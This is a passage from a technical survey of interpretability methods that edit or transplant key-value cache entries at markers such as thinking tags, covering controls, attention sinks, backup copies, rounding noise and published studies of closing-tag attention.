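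### An answer can follow the donor because the model reads a different line

An answer that matches the donor's doesn't prove that the transplanted entries contained that answer. In another test, Wu and Shomali gave Llama-3.1-8B a recipient prompt with `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 20`, `d = 11` and the operation `a = b + 1`, so the correct answer was 19. The donor had the same four values but the operation `a = c + 1`, which gives 21. After the transplant, the untrained model answered 21 in 64 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent without it. When they also masked the line `c = 20` in the recipient, the rate fell to zero.

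The transplanted entries had pointed the model to the line for `c`, and it took the number 20 from there, which the researchers call redirection. They then used a donor in which `b` had a different value and masked all four assignments. The untrained model gave the donor's result in 12 percent of cases, while trained readers did so in 47 to 51 percent.

A thinking tag might similarly hold the location of a result in the reasoning rather than the result itself. In the apple example, the sum is at the same place in both traces. If the closing tag held only that location, the transplanted entries would direct the model to the recipient's own 22, and the answer wouldn't change even though it depended on the tag. One remedy is to include equal-length pairs of traces in which the sum appears at different places.

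### Scoring a fixed text or letting the model write

After the edit, the experimenter can either feed the model a fixed text and record the probability of each token (teacher forcing) or let the model write its own continuation. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used both methods to study how much a model relies on individual steps of its reasoning. The experiments masked steps from all later tokens, at every layer, in three successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The problems were additions, in which the experimenter knows the intermediate results (the carries).

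With the reasoning and answer text fixed, masking a step in the last fifth of the reasoning produced an average divergence of 0.49 at the answer tokens of the final checkpoint. For earlier steps, the average was at most 0.11. Masking raised the probability of the answer tokens on average, wherever the step was. The divergence reflected changes elsewhere in the distribution, but it could easily have been misread as a sign that masking made the answer less likely.

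Dalton then let the models continue freely from a shared partial trace, with the mask still in place. Masking a step that used a carry did not change the corresponding digit much more often than masking a random step. The models could probably get the carry from the previous step, where they had computed it. The table gives the accuracy when both steps were masked.

| Checkpoint | No mask | Both carry steps | Random pair of steps |
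|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Final | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

The first checkpoint lost about as much accuracy as the final one, although its divergence scores on fixed text had been lower. Dalton suggests that small changes may build up once the model writes its own text. But the fixed-text scores came from masking one step at a time, while the accuracies came from masking two. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Masking both carry steps also changed unrelated digits and made the final checkpoint less likely to finish its answer, so the missing carry may not explain the whole loss.

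Scoring a transplant at a marker on a fixed text makes the two runs comparable token by token and can detect small effects. But the text itself supplies information. If the fixed answer begins "Ana has 22 apples", the model can get 22 from those words when predicting every later token, whatever the closing tag's cached entries contain. Free generation avoids this problem and shows what a user would see. However, one changed word near the start can change the rest of the answer, so free generation depends more on controls that measure how much change an arbitrary edit causes.

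### Controls, necessity and sufficiency

A transplant from a matched donor run tests sufficiency. If the answer changes to match the donor run's, the marker's entries are enough to change it in that context. A necessity test removes the information and checks whether the behaviour fails. The remaining controls show whether the effect comes from the information or from the editing itself.

| Transplant | What it tests | If the marker stores the fact |
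|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own entries | Whether the software works | No change |
| Entries from an unrelated donor | Whether any foreign entry has the same effect | No shift towards the matched donor's answer |
| The marker's entries from a matched donor | Sufficiency | The donor's answer |
| All relevant positions except the marker | Necessity of the marker | The recipient's answer, unless another copy exists |
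| Keys only, or values only | Whether either part is sufficient alone | Depends on how the model uses them |
| Entries from identical text after a different context | Whether the entries carry more than the words | The donor's answer |

Putting the recipient's own entries back should reproduce its output exactly, as it did for Wu and Shomali. The experimenter should copy these entries from the stored cache, because recomputing the same text can give slightly different numbers. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) isolated this difference by exchanging whole caches between replays of the same text. The unrelated donor matters most when the patch changes the answer, because damage could also change it.

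Comparing positions helps show where the information is. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) changed a single token in a rule so that the model reached the opposite conclusion. Transplanting the cached entries of the tokens after the rule reproduced the whole reversal. Patching the changed token reproduced none of it, because the later entries already contained the information. Patching only the eight most influential later positions reproduced 74 to 79 percent of the effect, compared with at most 3.5 percent for eight random ones.

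Wu and Shomali tested sufficiency and necessity at a single token, the `b` in `a = b + 1`. In the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, transplanting this token's entries made the answer follow the donor in 34 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when they transplanted the whole operation line and 1 percent when they transplanted only the line's other tokens. To test necessity, they overwrote the token's entries in layers 12 to 15 with those from a prompt that named an unassigned variable, and accuracy fell by 75 percentage points from 99 percent. In Mistral-7B, later tokens held a partial backup copy of the information, so a necessity test at one position can underestimate how much the model uses it.

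The same study includes something close to a marker, the fixed comment "state saved", which followed the operation in one set of prompts. Because of that position, the comment's entries could have summarised everything before it. When the trained readers had access to only that line, they answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, no better than chance. But Wu and Shomali had trained them to read the operation line, so the comment could still have held information in another form.

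### Identical words, different documents

The last control in the table is the closest to a thinking tag, because the tag is the same token in both runs. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on it in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a short document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. A model answers "Paris" whether the document is "The capital of France is Paris" or "Snow melted slowly on the hills", but it reports the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

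For each fact, the documents had the same number of tokens, so every later token had the same position in both runs. The wording of the question and answer was also identical. After the model answered, the researchers replaced the cached entries for the question and answer with those from the other run, left the recipient's document in the cache, and only then asked about the source.

In all four models, 100 percent of the reports followed the donor, in both directions. Patching in the recipient's own entries, or those of a donor with the same kind of document, changed no reports. Removing or replacing the document after the answer also changed none, although the models could quote the replacement when asked. The reports therefore depended on information stored at the question and answer tokens while the model was answering.

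The 100 percent covers only runs whose answer and original report matched what Afendulev and colleagues expected. These made up at least 92 percent of runs in most conditions, but only 81 to 82 percent for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant documents. They counted whichever of two labels had the higher probability as the report, which agreed with the model's freely written one-word reply at least 99.6 percent of the time. With only two labels, though, damage can look like agreement with the donor, so the result depends on the absence of any changes in the control transplants.

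They also tested keys and values separately when transplanting only the question's entries. Each cell gives the percentage of reports that changed, first in OLMo-3-7B and then in Qwen3-8B.

| Entries replaced | Report changes from document to knowledge | Report changes from knowledge to document |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 92.9 / 100 | 90.9 / 98.3 |
| Keys only | 0 / 0 | 54.5 / 5.2 |
| Values only | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

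Transplanting keys and values together changed the report from document to knowledge, but transplanting either alone did not. The paper leaves open how the two interact. Transplanting the question's and answer's entries separately gave a similar result in OLMo-3.1-32B. The report changed from knowledge to document in 30 percent of cases with only the question's entries, in none with only the answer's, and in 100 percent with both. A null result at one marker could likewise occur because neighbouring tokens still have the recipient's entries.

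Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the vectors that carried the effect. For each layer, they computed the average difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, which gives a direction $u$ of length one. In a full transplant, they put the recipient's component along this direction back into each donor value:

$$v' = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle\, u + \langle v_R, u\rangle\, u$$

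They did the same for the keys, using a rotation that kept each key's length. The share of reports that changed fell from 100 percent to 1.1 percent in OLMo-3-7B and to zero in Qwen3-8B, so the transfer depended on this component. Transferring only the donor's component, with the rest of the recipient's entries unchanged, changed 97.9 percent of reports in OLMo-3-7B and 100 percent in Qwen3-8B. When they instead restored other components that captured a comparable share of the difference between the runs, 100 and 94.7 percent of reports still changed, respectively.

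The component may record that the document was relevant, that the model used it, or both, and the experiment doesn't settle which. The transplanted entries also included the template tokens between the document and the answer. These tokens count as markers here, but the published swaps don't separate their effect from that of the words in the question.

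## Why an ablation can change the answer for the wrong reason

Editing a marker's cached entries can change the answer even if those entries held no information about the problem. It can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally reads the marker. Researchers have measured several of the causes, and a suitable control would reveal most of them.

### Cache states that never occur in normal use

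When Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues zeroed part of a prompt's cache, the model repeated one word endlessly. This looks like distribution shift, in which an edit puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use and its behaviour reflects the damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later ones, because they all read from the same residual stream.

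*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching can cause the same problem. Suppose that normal states are points in a disc of radius $r$. If you take the first coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ and the second coordinate of the state $(0, r)$, you get $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, so it is outside the disc even though each coordinate is normal. Transplanting a marker's keys without its values, or some layers without others, mixes two runs in the same way. Averaging can also produce an abnormal state. If the normal states formed a ring, their mean would be in the empty middle.

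Such a state may still be harmless. If $q \cdot \delta = 0$, changing a key from $k$ to $k + \delta$ has no effect on a later query $q$, because the attention score stays the same. Grant and colleagues contrast harmless cases with "pernicious" ones, where the edit activates pathways that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. Those pathways can produce the answer the experimenter predicted, so a successful prediction doesn't rule out distribution shift.

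One control is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did by rerunning its zeroing experiments with averages instead of zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests the constant that harms the model's predictions least. If accuracy falls even with that constant, the drop is probably not due to a poor choice of replacement.

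Another control measures how unusual the edited state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, computes the distance of a patched state $a$ from normal states with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

By default it flags states with $D$ above 2, and it treats a flagged state as suspect if the patch also changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference. That threshold would be too strict for a marker's cached keys, because normal keys with 128 components would typically have a $D$ of about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$ if they followed a Gaussian distribution. An experimenter would do better to compare edited entries with normal ones that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

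### Removing an attention sink

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies of attention sinks. They define a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but carries little information. The sink is usually the first token, which in LLaMA and similar models often receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. *ValueDiff* (2026) attributes this attention to the sink's key, which aligns with most queries and so gets high scores.

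Markers could plausibly be attention sinks, because sinks also form on full stops and newlines. Which token becomes a sink can depend on the rest of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few tokens have some activations far larger than all others, and that attention concentrates on those tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens were the starting token and the first full stop or newline. *House of Cards* (2024) found these extreme values on the first full stop in Mistral-7B, but not when the text began with a special start token.

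Most markers are probably much weaker sinks than the first token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, but don't have larger values in the extreme components. Su and colleagues cite 1,000 times the average as one criterion for a sink.

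*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed that when the cache kept only the most recent tokens, a model's predictions became much worse as soon as the initial tokens, which served as its sink, dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 restored the predictions. Replacing those four with newlines worked about as well, so the predictions depended on having tokens at those positions but not on their original content. Someone who had only removed the tokens might have concluded that they held vital information.

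Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, explain the damage by treating the sink as a gate. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

$$\text{output} \approx (1 - p_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde p_j\, v_j$$

where $\tilde p_j$ are the weights the other tokens would have without the sink. A sink with a weight of 0.95 reduces the head's output to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be, and masking the sink makes the output twenty times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, likewise find that sinks adjust the outputs of individual heads, and that they also bias heads towards nearby tokens.

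Zeroing the value should leave this gate intact. Fu and colleagues tested this on the first token, either in every head or only in heads that gave that token more than 75 percent of their attention on average. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores in percent.

| First token's value | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (text completion) | GSM8K (school maths) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
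| Intact | 75.4 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Zeroed in sink heads only | 75.5 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Zeroed in all heads | 50.3 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The first token's value had almost no effect in the sink heads. Fu and colleagues also call the drop from zeroing it in all heads negligible. That fits the larger Qwen3-14B, whose average fell from 66.9 to 65.9, but not a loss of 25 points on MMLU. That loss is a warning for tests on markers, because zeroing the entry removed a third of the MMLU score even though the first token can attend only to itself, so its entry holds nothing about the problem beyond which token came first. An experimenter who tested only school maths would have missed the loss.

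The amount of attention removed also matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that eliminating the sink consistently worsened performance, while moderately weakening it improved performance. Patches to the residual stream carry a similar risk. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), deleting what certain feed-forward layers added to the start token's column was enough to eliminate the sink.

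Masking may affect GPT-OSS differently because its softmax includes a learned sink, which adds a term to the denominator but has no value vector. The sink can still absorb surplus attention when an experimenter masks a marker, so masking should do less general damage than in a model without one. A difference between the two models therefore needn't mean that their markers hold different amounts of information. Within one model, mean replacement or a transplant from an unrelated problem is a better control than masking, since either can preserve the marker's role as an attention sink.

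### Backup copies

Even without a second copy of the information, a null result can mislead because other components compensate for the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when the researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and found that the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers. An ablation can therefore understate how much the model normally relies on the removed part.

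In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) measured how much copies of a number in written reasoning back each other up. They gave GPT-OSS-20B additions of two three-digit numbers, with 256 reasoning texts that differed only in the numbers. A typical text contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the 511 to a number such as 611 and checked whether the model's next sum changed to match, in this case to 641.

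| Number changed | Next sum follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

Testing each copy separately would suggest that neither matters much, but together they determined the sum every time. The reasoning also states the final answer twice. Changing only the second statement never changed the model's output, but changing both did so in 99.2 percent of cases.

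For a marker, the corresponding control has four conditions: editing nothing, editing the marker, editing the suspected copies, and editing both. If editing the marker has an effect only when the copies are also edited, the marker holds a backup. This test works only if accuracy with just the copies edited is still high enough to fall further.

### The model can change its route in response to the edit

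The 21.1 percent for the second 511 might mean that the model rarely uses this number. Kang and colleagues suspected instead that the model uses it in ordinary runs but relies on it less when it doesn't fit the rest of the text. To test this, they recorded the attention weights from 20 other additions with no changed numbers and imposed them on the runs with a changed 511, so that the model had to distribute its attention as it would over normal text.

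When the researchers imposed the normal attention weights, the next sum followed the changed number 73.3 percent of the time, up from 21.1 percent. To check whether imposing any weights would raise the rate, they also imposed weights from 20 additions that contained a changed number, and the rate was 14.7 percent. Changing the text had evidently shifted the model's attention to another causal pathway that led back to the original answer.

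A second experiment patched the internal state at the second 511, one layer at a time. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the changed sum, while earlier and later ones mostly produced the original. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model uses its early layers to detect the mismatch and can then still redirect its attention, but that a patch in the middle layers comes too late for this.

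It remains unclear how the model detects the mismatch. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt and backtracking from the residual stream at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, while subtracting random directions had no meaningful effect. But on average, states at changed numbers did not point further in the doubt direction than states at normal ones.

Imposing attention weights can also disrupt the model's output. At the first summation step, weights from changed runs made the model output seemingly random numbers. At the first statement of the final answer, both sets of weights made the model less likely to follow the change, although the hypothesis predicts that the normal set would make it more likely to. The study covers only one easy task, and the contrast was clearest at the step described here, but it is still good evidence that the choice of layer and the treatment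 of attention can determine whether a step appears to matter.

A transplant at a thinking tag could have the same effect. If the donor's tag holds 23 and the recipient's reasoning gives 22, the model may attend less to the tag, and the experimenter would underestimate how much it normally uses the information there. Comparing the attention weights on the tag before and after the transplant would show whether they shifted. Imposing the earlier weights would test whether the shift matters, provided the same procedure doesn't disrupt unedited runs.

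### Copies made before the edit

Another possible reason the patches in the last layers fail is that attention in earlier layers has already copied the relevant information from 511 to the tokens after it, so changing the original no longer affects them.

Editing a marker's cache entries just before the answer can also be too late, because the cache entries of intermediate tokens may already contain information from the marker. A control is to make the same edit immediately after the marker, keep the text fixed, and compare the results. If only the early edit has an effect, this suggests that the intermediate tokens carried the information.

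### Answers the scorer can't read

Automated scoring usually extracts a final answer from the model's output and compares it with the correct one. If masking a closing tag makes the model resume its reasoning, the model may reach the length limit before it answers, or put the answer outside the part of the output that the scorer checks. Suppose the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 60 out of 100, but 28 of the 40 failures contain no readable answer. Only 12 outputs contain a wrong answer, so masking the tag may have affected the format more than the calculation.

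Leaving out the unreadable outputs can still bias the result, because the remaining questions may be easier than average. It is better to report the unreadable outputs separately and repeat the test with a longer output limit. Supplying the opening words of the answer and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers avoids the need to extract an answer from the generated text.

A correct final answer can also hide an effect. Kang and colleagues read 60 continuations that the model had written freely after a changed number. In 44 the model corrected the error, and in 2 it carried the error through to a wrong sum. In the other 14 it reached the correct sum by adding an unnecessary step or by giving an answer that did not follow from its reasoning. A score based only on the final sum would count 58 of the 60 as unaffected.

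### Rounding differences between caches

Two caches for the same text can lead to different answers, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the order of operations can affect the rounding. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* compared caches built one token at a time with caches built in a single pass over the same tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model, derived from Qwen2.5, wrote three lines of reasoning, then a section merging them, then an answer. The comparison began just after the structural marker that opens the merging section.

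The test used 200 difficult science questions and two number formats, the usual 16-bit format (BF16) and the more precise 32-bit format (FP32).

| Difference between the two caches' outputs | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Answer | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Whether the answer was correct | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The two caches always led to the same first token, and in the initial BF16 comparison the continuations typically diverged 88 tokens later. Repeating either construction gave identical results, so running the experiment twice would not reveal the problem. Accuracy would hardly reveal it either, because the model answered 93 questions correctly with one cache and 95 with the other.

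The study then swapped the keys and values of the whole cache, at all 48 layers, for 24 of the questions whose continuations diverged. In both directions, all 24 continuations followed the donor cache exactly. In eight cases where the original continuations agreed, the swap did not change them.

Rounding differences alone can change some answers after a transplant if the experimenter takes the recipient's cache from ordinary generation but computes the donor's in a single pass. Copying the recipient's stored entries back won't detect this, since the numbers are identical. The experiment needs a same-example transplant as a control, in which the donor cache contains the recipient's own text but is computed the same way as the other donors. Because the text is the same, this transplant can't change answers by transferring information about a different problem. The share of answers it changes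 is therefore the experiment's noise level.

The study exchanged whole caches, so its 49 changed answers don't measure the noise from exchanging a single marker, which may be much lower. Rounding also doesn't explain why answers would repeatedly match another problem's result. Rounding mainly affects experiments that count any changed answer as an effect, and building both caches the same way removes most of this noise.

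### Choosing positions after seeing the results

An experimenter who tests 20 markers at 28 layers each makes 560 comparisons. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 28 will appear to show an effect even when there is none, and reporting only the best position would present noise as a finding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives. For a marker, these could include ordinary tokens at similar distances from the answer and donors assigned at random. The experimenter should run the same search on these alternatives,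 because the best of 560 random comparisons will also look impressive.

The stage-replay study shows how to deal with selection bias. Its 24 transplants used questions already known to diverge, so the perfect result doesn't show how common such cases are. For a second test, on a later version of the model, the study chose 48 texts by length and identifier before seeing any outcomes. The continuations diverged in 43 of them, and all 43 followed the donor in both directions. The other five texts served as controls, one fewer than the study had required in advance for its strongest conclusion, so it reported the replication as conditional. A marker experiment can also guard against selection bias by choosing positions and layers on one set of problems and testing them on another.

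### Reading masking, mean replacement and transplants together

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter uses 100 matched pairs and edits the closing tag at every layer. The experimenter also blocks the answer tokens from attending to the written results, but lets them attend to the question. Without the tag edit, the model gives the correct answer 80 times and the donor's answer once.

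| Role of the tag | Masking: correct | Mean replacement: correct | Matched transplant: correct / donor's answer | Typical failures under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 25 | 27 | 20 / 58 | Plausible but wrong results |
| Signal | 40 | 79 | 80 / 1 | Reasoning resumes after the tag |
| Sink | 35 | 78 | 79 / 1 | Repetition and unrelated errors |
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 / 1 | No new failures |

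Ablating a tag can cause a failure whether the tag carries a signal or acts as an attention sink. Only the kind of failure differs, which is weak evidence for telling the two roles apart. Zeroing the tag's value while keeping its key would help distinguish them, because a pure sink should still work but a signal carried by the value should disappear. Many tags may also act as a signal in some heads and a sink in others, as the first token apparently does in Qwen3-8B.

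The results expected if the tag plays no role can also occur if the tag's entries store information that is fully duplicated elsewhere. If masking those entries leaves 80 correct answers but transplanting a donor's entries produces the donor's answer 30 times, the tag's entries can influence the answer although the model doesn't need them.

The effect is harder to interpret if masking and mean replacement both cause a fall to 40 but patching causes no movement towards the donor. The average entry may be abnormal, or the tag may hold something that both problems share, such as the type of calculation or the location of the result. A donor that differs in that respect could distinguish these explanations.

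Even the storage pattern doesn't show that the model reads the tag in ordinary use. Hiding the written results is also an intervention, and the model may read the tag only because it can't read the results. Leaving the results visible avoids this problem, but the model may then ignore a transplanted tag that contradicts them.

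## What tests at the opening and closing thinking tags have found

How strongly later tokens attend to a closing tag can affect whether a model stops reasoning and answers. No published study seems to have copied the tag's cached entries from one problem to another and reported the effect on the answer, so it is still unknown whether those entries also hold information about the specific problem. The evidence so far comes from attention measurements, patches at ordinary reasoning tokens, and one study that strengthened and weakened attention to an inserted closing tag.

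### Attention into and out of the closing tag

In *SyncThink*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that the closing tag stores the reasoning. Their method saves computation by inserting the closing tag once the model ranks it high enough as the next token. They argue that this is safe because the tag compresses the reasoning into a summary, and the model writes its answer mainly from that summary.

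Their main evidence is an example from the school maths benchmark GSM8K. At layer 29, attention concentrated on the closing tag, and individual reasoning tokens received almost none. They also calculated saliency, which multiplies an attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. Saliency was negligible from the reasoning directly to the answer, but much larger from the reasoning to the closing tag and from the tag to the answer.

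Saliency has a simple interpretation for a single attention head with output $o = \sum_j p_j v_j$. If $p_m$ is the weight on the closing tag and $L$ is the loss, then

$$p_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_m} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o} \cdot (p_m v_m)$$

The right-hand side estimates how much the tag's term $p_m v_m$ contributes to the loss, so saliency roughly predicts the effect of zeroing the tag's value. The prediction is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a heavily attended value is a large one. High saliency also doesn't show whether the tag stores information or acts as a signal, because losing either function could make the answer text less likely.

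The example has other weaknesses as evidence for storage. Attention was concentrated at layer 29, but saliency was low on all the main paths above layer 20, so by the same analysis that attention had little effect on the loss. An attention sink, which usually means a token that attracts attention but carries little information, would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues do call the tag a kind of attention sink, but they use the term for a token that gathers context.

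GSM8K is also a poor test of whether the answer depends on stored reasoning. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6 percent with full reasoning and 88.1 percent without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model still wrote 266 tokens on average, enough to work out a simple problem in the answer itself. A weak direct link from reasoning to answer is therefore unsurprising on this benchmark, regardless of what the tag does.

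Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, measured attention from the closing tag to the reasoning before it. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tag attended most to passages that began a line of reasoning or summarised a conclusion. They used these attention weights to decide which reasoning tokens to delete from the cache. Every 200 tokens, they inserted an instruction to stop and summarise, followed by a closing tag, and recorded the tag's attention weights. They then deleted the tokens that received the least attention, starting with the reasoning steps that received the least, removed the instruction and the tag, and let the model continue.

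This raised the model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 57.9 to 63.4 percent. The benefit of using the tag to choose which tokens to delete is less clear, because deleting random tokens also helped on one of the two competition sets where Choi and colleagues tested this. Each set has only 30 problems.

| Tokens deleted from the cache | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 7 |
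| Random | 11 | 10 |
| Least attended by the closing tag | 14 | 11 |

The tag's attention also depended on the text before it. In a test on 40 problems from another competition, AMC 2023, Choi and colleagues deleted single tokens rather than working step by step. The model solved 28 problems when they inserted the tag without the instruction and 31 when they included the instruction.

These measurements show that information from the reasoning can enter the closing tag's column, which must happen if the tag is to store it. But the model may use that information only to predict the next token. The experiment didn't test what later tokens get from the tag's cache entries, because it deleted reasoning tokens and removed the tag before the model continued.

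*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict *SyncThink*. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from answer tokens in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, using 100 responses per model on each of two datasets. On average across all layers and heads, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning and very little to either thinking tag. They conclude that the tags probably mark boundaries rather than store or summarise what came before.

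Both results could be true of the same model, because a low average doesn't rule out a few heads that rely on the tag. If 10 of a model's 1,000 attention heads put all their attention on the closing tag and the rest put none there, the average weight on the tag is 0.01. The comparison with the reasoning is also uneven, because the reasoning's share is a total over hundreds of tokens, while the tag is a single token.

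Zhang and colleagues did find heads that, as the model writes its answer, attend to successive parts of the reasoning in roughly their original order. Most of these heads are in the middle layers, for example layers 8 to 16 in the Llama model. The model may therefore get much of what it needs directly from the reasoning, without a summary at the tag.

### Patches at the reasoning tokens

To go beyond attention weights, Zhang and colleagues patched the residual stream at reasoning tokens. They used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The model's reasoning on the two questions differed in length and format, so they padded the texts to equal length and gave both the same kind of concluding phrase. They then patched one token at one layer at a time.

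Zhang and colleagues measured the result as a normalised difference between the scores of the two possible answers. A value near 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 means the answer flipped. In the pentagon example, patching the token that states the answer in the reasoning raised the measure to about 0.5. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but it is only about halfway to a flip, though it still shows that the state at that reasoning token influences the answer.

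The effect of patching the reasoning token faded in later layers. At around the same layers, patching the tokens just before the final answer began to have an effect. Zhang and colleagues found the same transition across other question pairs. This suggests that the middle layers carry the information from the reasoning to the answer.

The experiment doesn't show whether any of this information passes through the closing tag. The tag comes after the patched token, so the model computes the tag's later-layer entries from the patched state. Answer tokens could get the changed information from the reasoning token, from the tag or from both. To separate these routes, an experimenter could repeat the patch while keeping the tag's entries at their unpatched values. If the effect shrank, part of it had passed through the tag.

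### Strengthening attention to an inserted closing tag

Koh and colleagues applied attention biasing to closing thinking tags inserted by methods that stop reasoning once the model seems to have reached an answer. Models that keep reasoning after such a tag often write their own closing tag later.

The experiments tested two rules for ending a model's thinking early. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait", and inserts the closing tag if the model's confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for an answer every 256 tokens and inserts the tag once three successive answers agree. The experiments covered four models and 2,087 questions from five benchmarks: three of competition maths, one of school maths and one of graduate-level science.

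The models wrote a second closing tag only when the first had been inserted rather than generated by the model. This happened more often when the exit rule had cut more of the reasoning. In R1-Distill-14B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate on one maths benchmark was about 40 percent when the exit rule DEER had cut at least 90 percent of the reasoning. The text before the second tag also looked like reasoning. It contained nearly all the uses of "Wait", and its length correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens the exit rule saved.

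Koh and colleagues then had each model answer twice from the same shortened reasoning, with and without a positive bias on the inserted tag. The bias was 4 for R1-Distill-14B and 2 for the other models. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, first without and then with the bias.

| Model | Exit rule | Answers with a second closing tag (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
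| R1-Distill-1.5B | DEER | 2.2 → 0.1 | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5 → 48.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5 → 0.0 | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2 → 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | DEER | 16.3 → 3.8 | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3 → 75.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | DynaSoR | 28.4 → 13.0 | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.4 → 0.2 | 917 → 832 | 82.9 → 82.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.9 → 1.5 | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3 → 74.5 |
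| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9 → 28.0 | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2 → 81.1 |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8 → 14.8 | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2 → 80.3 |

The bias reduced second closing tags and shortened answers in all eight comparisons. Accuracy rose in four and fell in four.

A bias of 4 is a strong intervention because it multiplies the odds of attending to the tag by about 55. A weight of 0.01 becomes 0.36, and all other tokens lose about a third of their share. A bias of 8 would raise the same weight to 0.97, leaving almost no attention for the question or the reasoning. This may explain why Koh and colleagues found that the benefits stopped at around 4 and that the output became unstable at 8.

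### Controls at other tokens

A large bias on one token takes attention away from all the others, so biasing any token might shorten the answer. Koh and colleagues tested this in R1-Distill-14B by biasing three other positions: the opening tag, the token just before the closing tag, and the token ten places before the closing tag. Biasing the opening tag or the more distant token did not clearly reduce second closing tags or answer length. Biasing the token just before the closing tag increased both. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern.

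These controls make a general loss of attention an unlikely explanation. They aren't perfectly matched, because the same bias produces different final weights at tokens with different starting weights. If the opening tag starts at 0.001 and the closing tag at 0.01, a bias of 4 raises them to 0.05 and 0.36. A stricter control would adjust the bias so that each token ends up with the same weight.

The token just before the closing tag is usually a line break, which elsewhere in the reasoning normally precedes more reasoning. The opposite effect at this token may occur because its key-value entries signal that the reasoning will continue, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

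Koh and colleagues also compared the bias with changes to the text or to the choice of tokens. The results below are for R1-Distill-14B with DEER, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Change | Answers with a second closing tag (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 1,252 | 73.3 |
| Bias of 4 | 3.8 | 667 | 75.1 |
| Bias of −4 | 13.3 | 1,658 | 71.2 |
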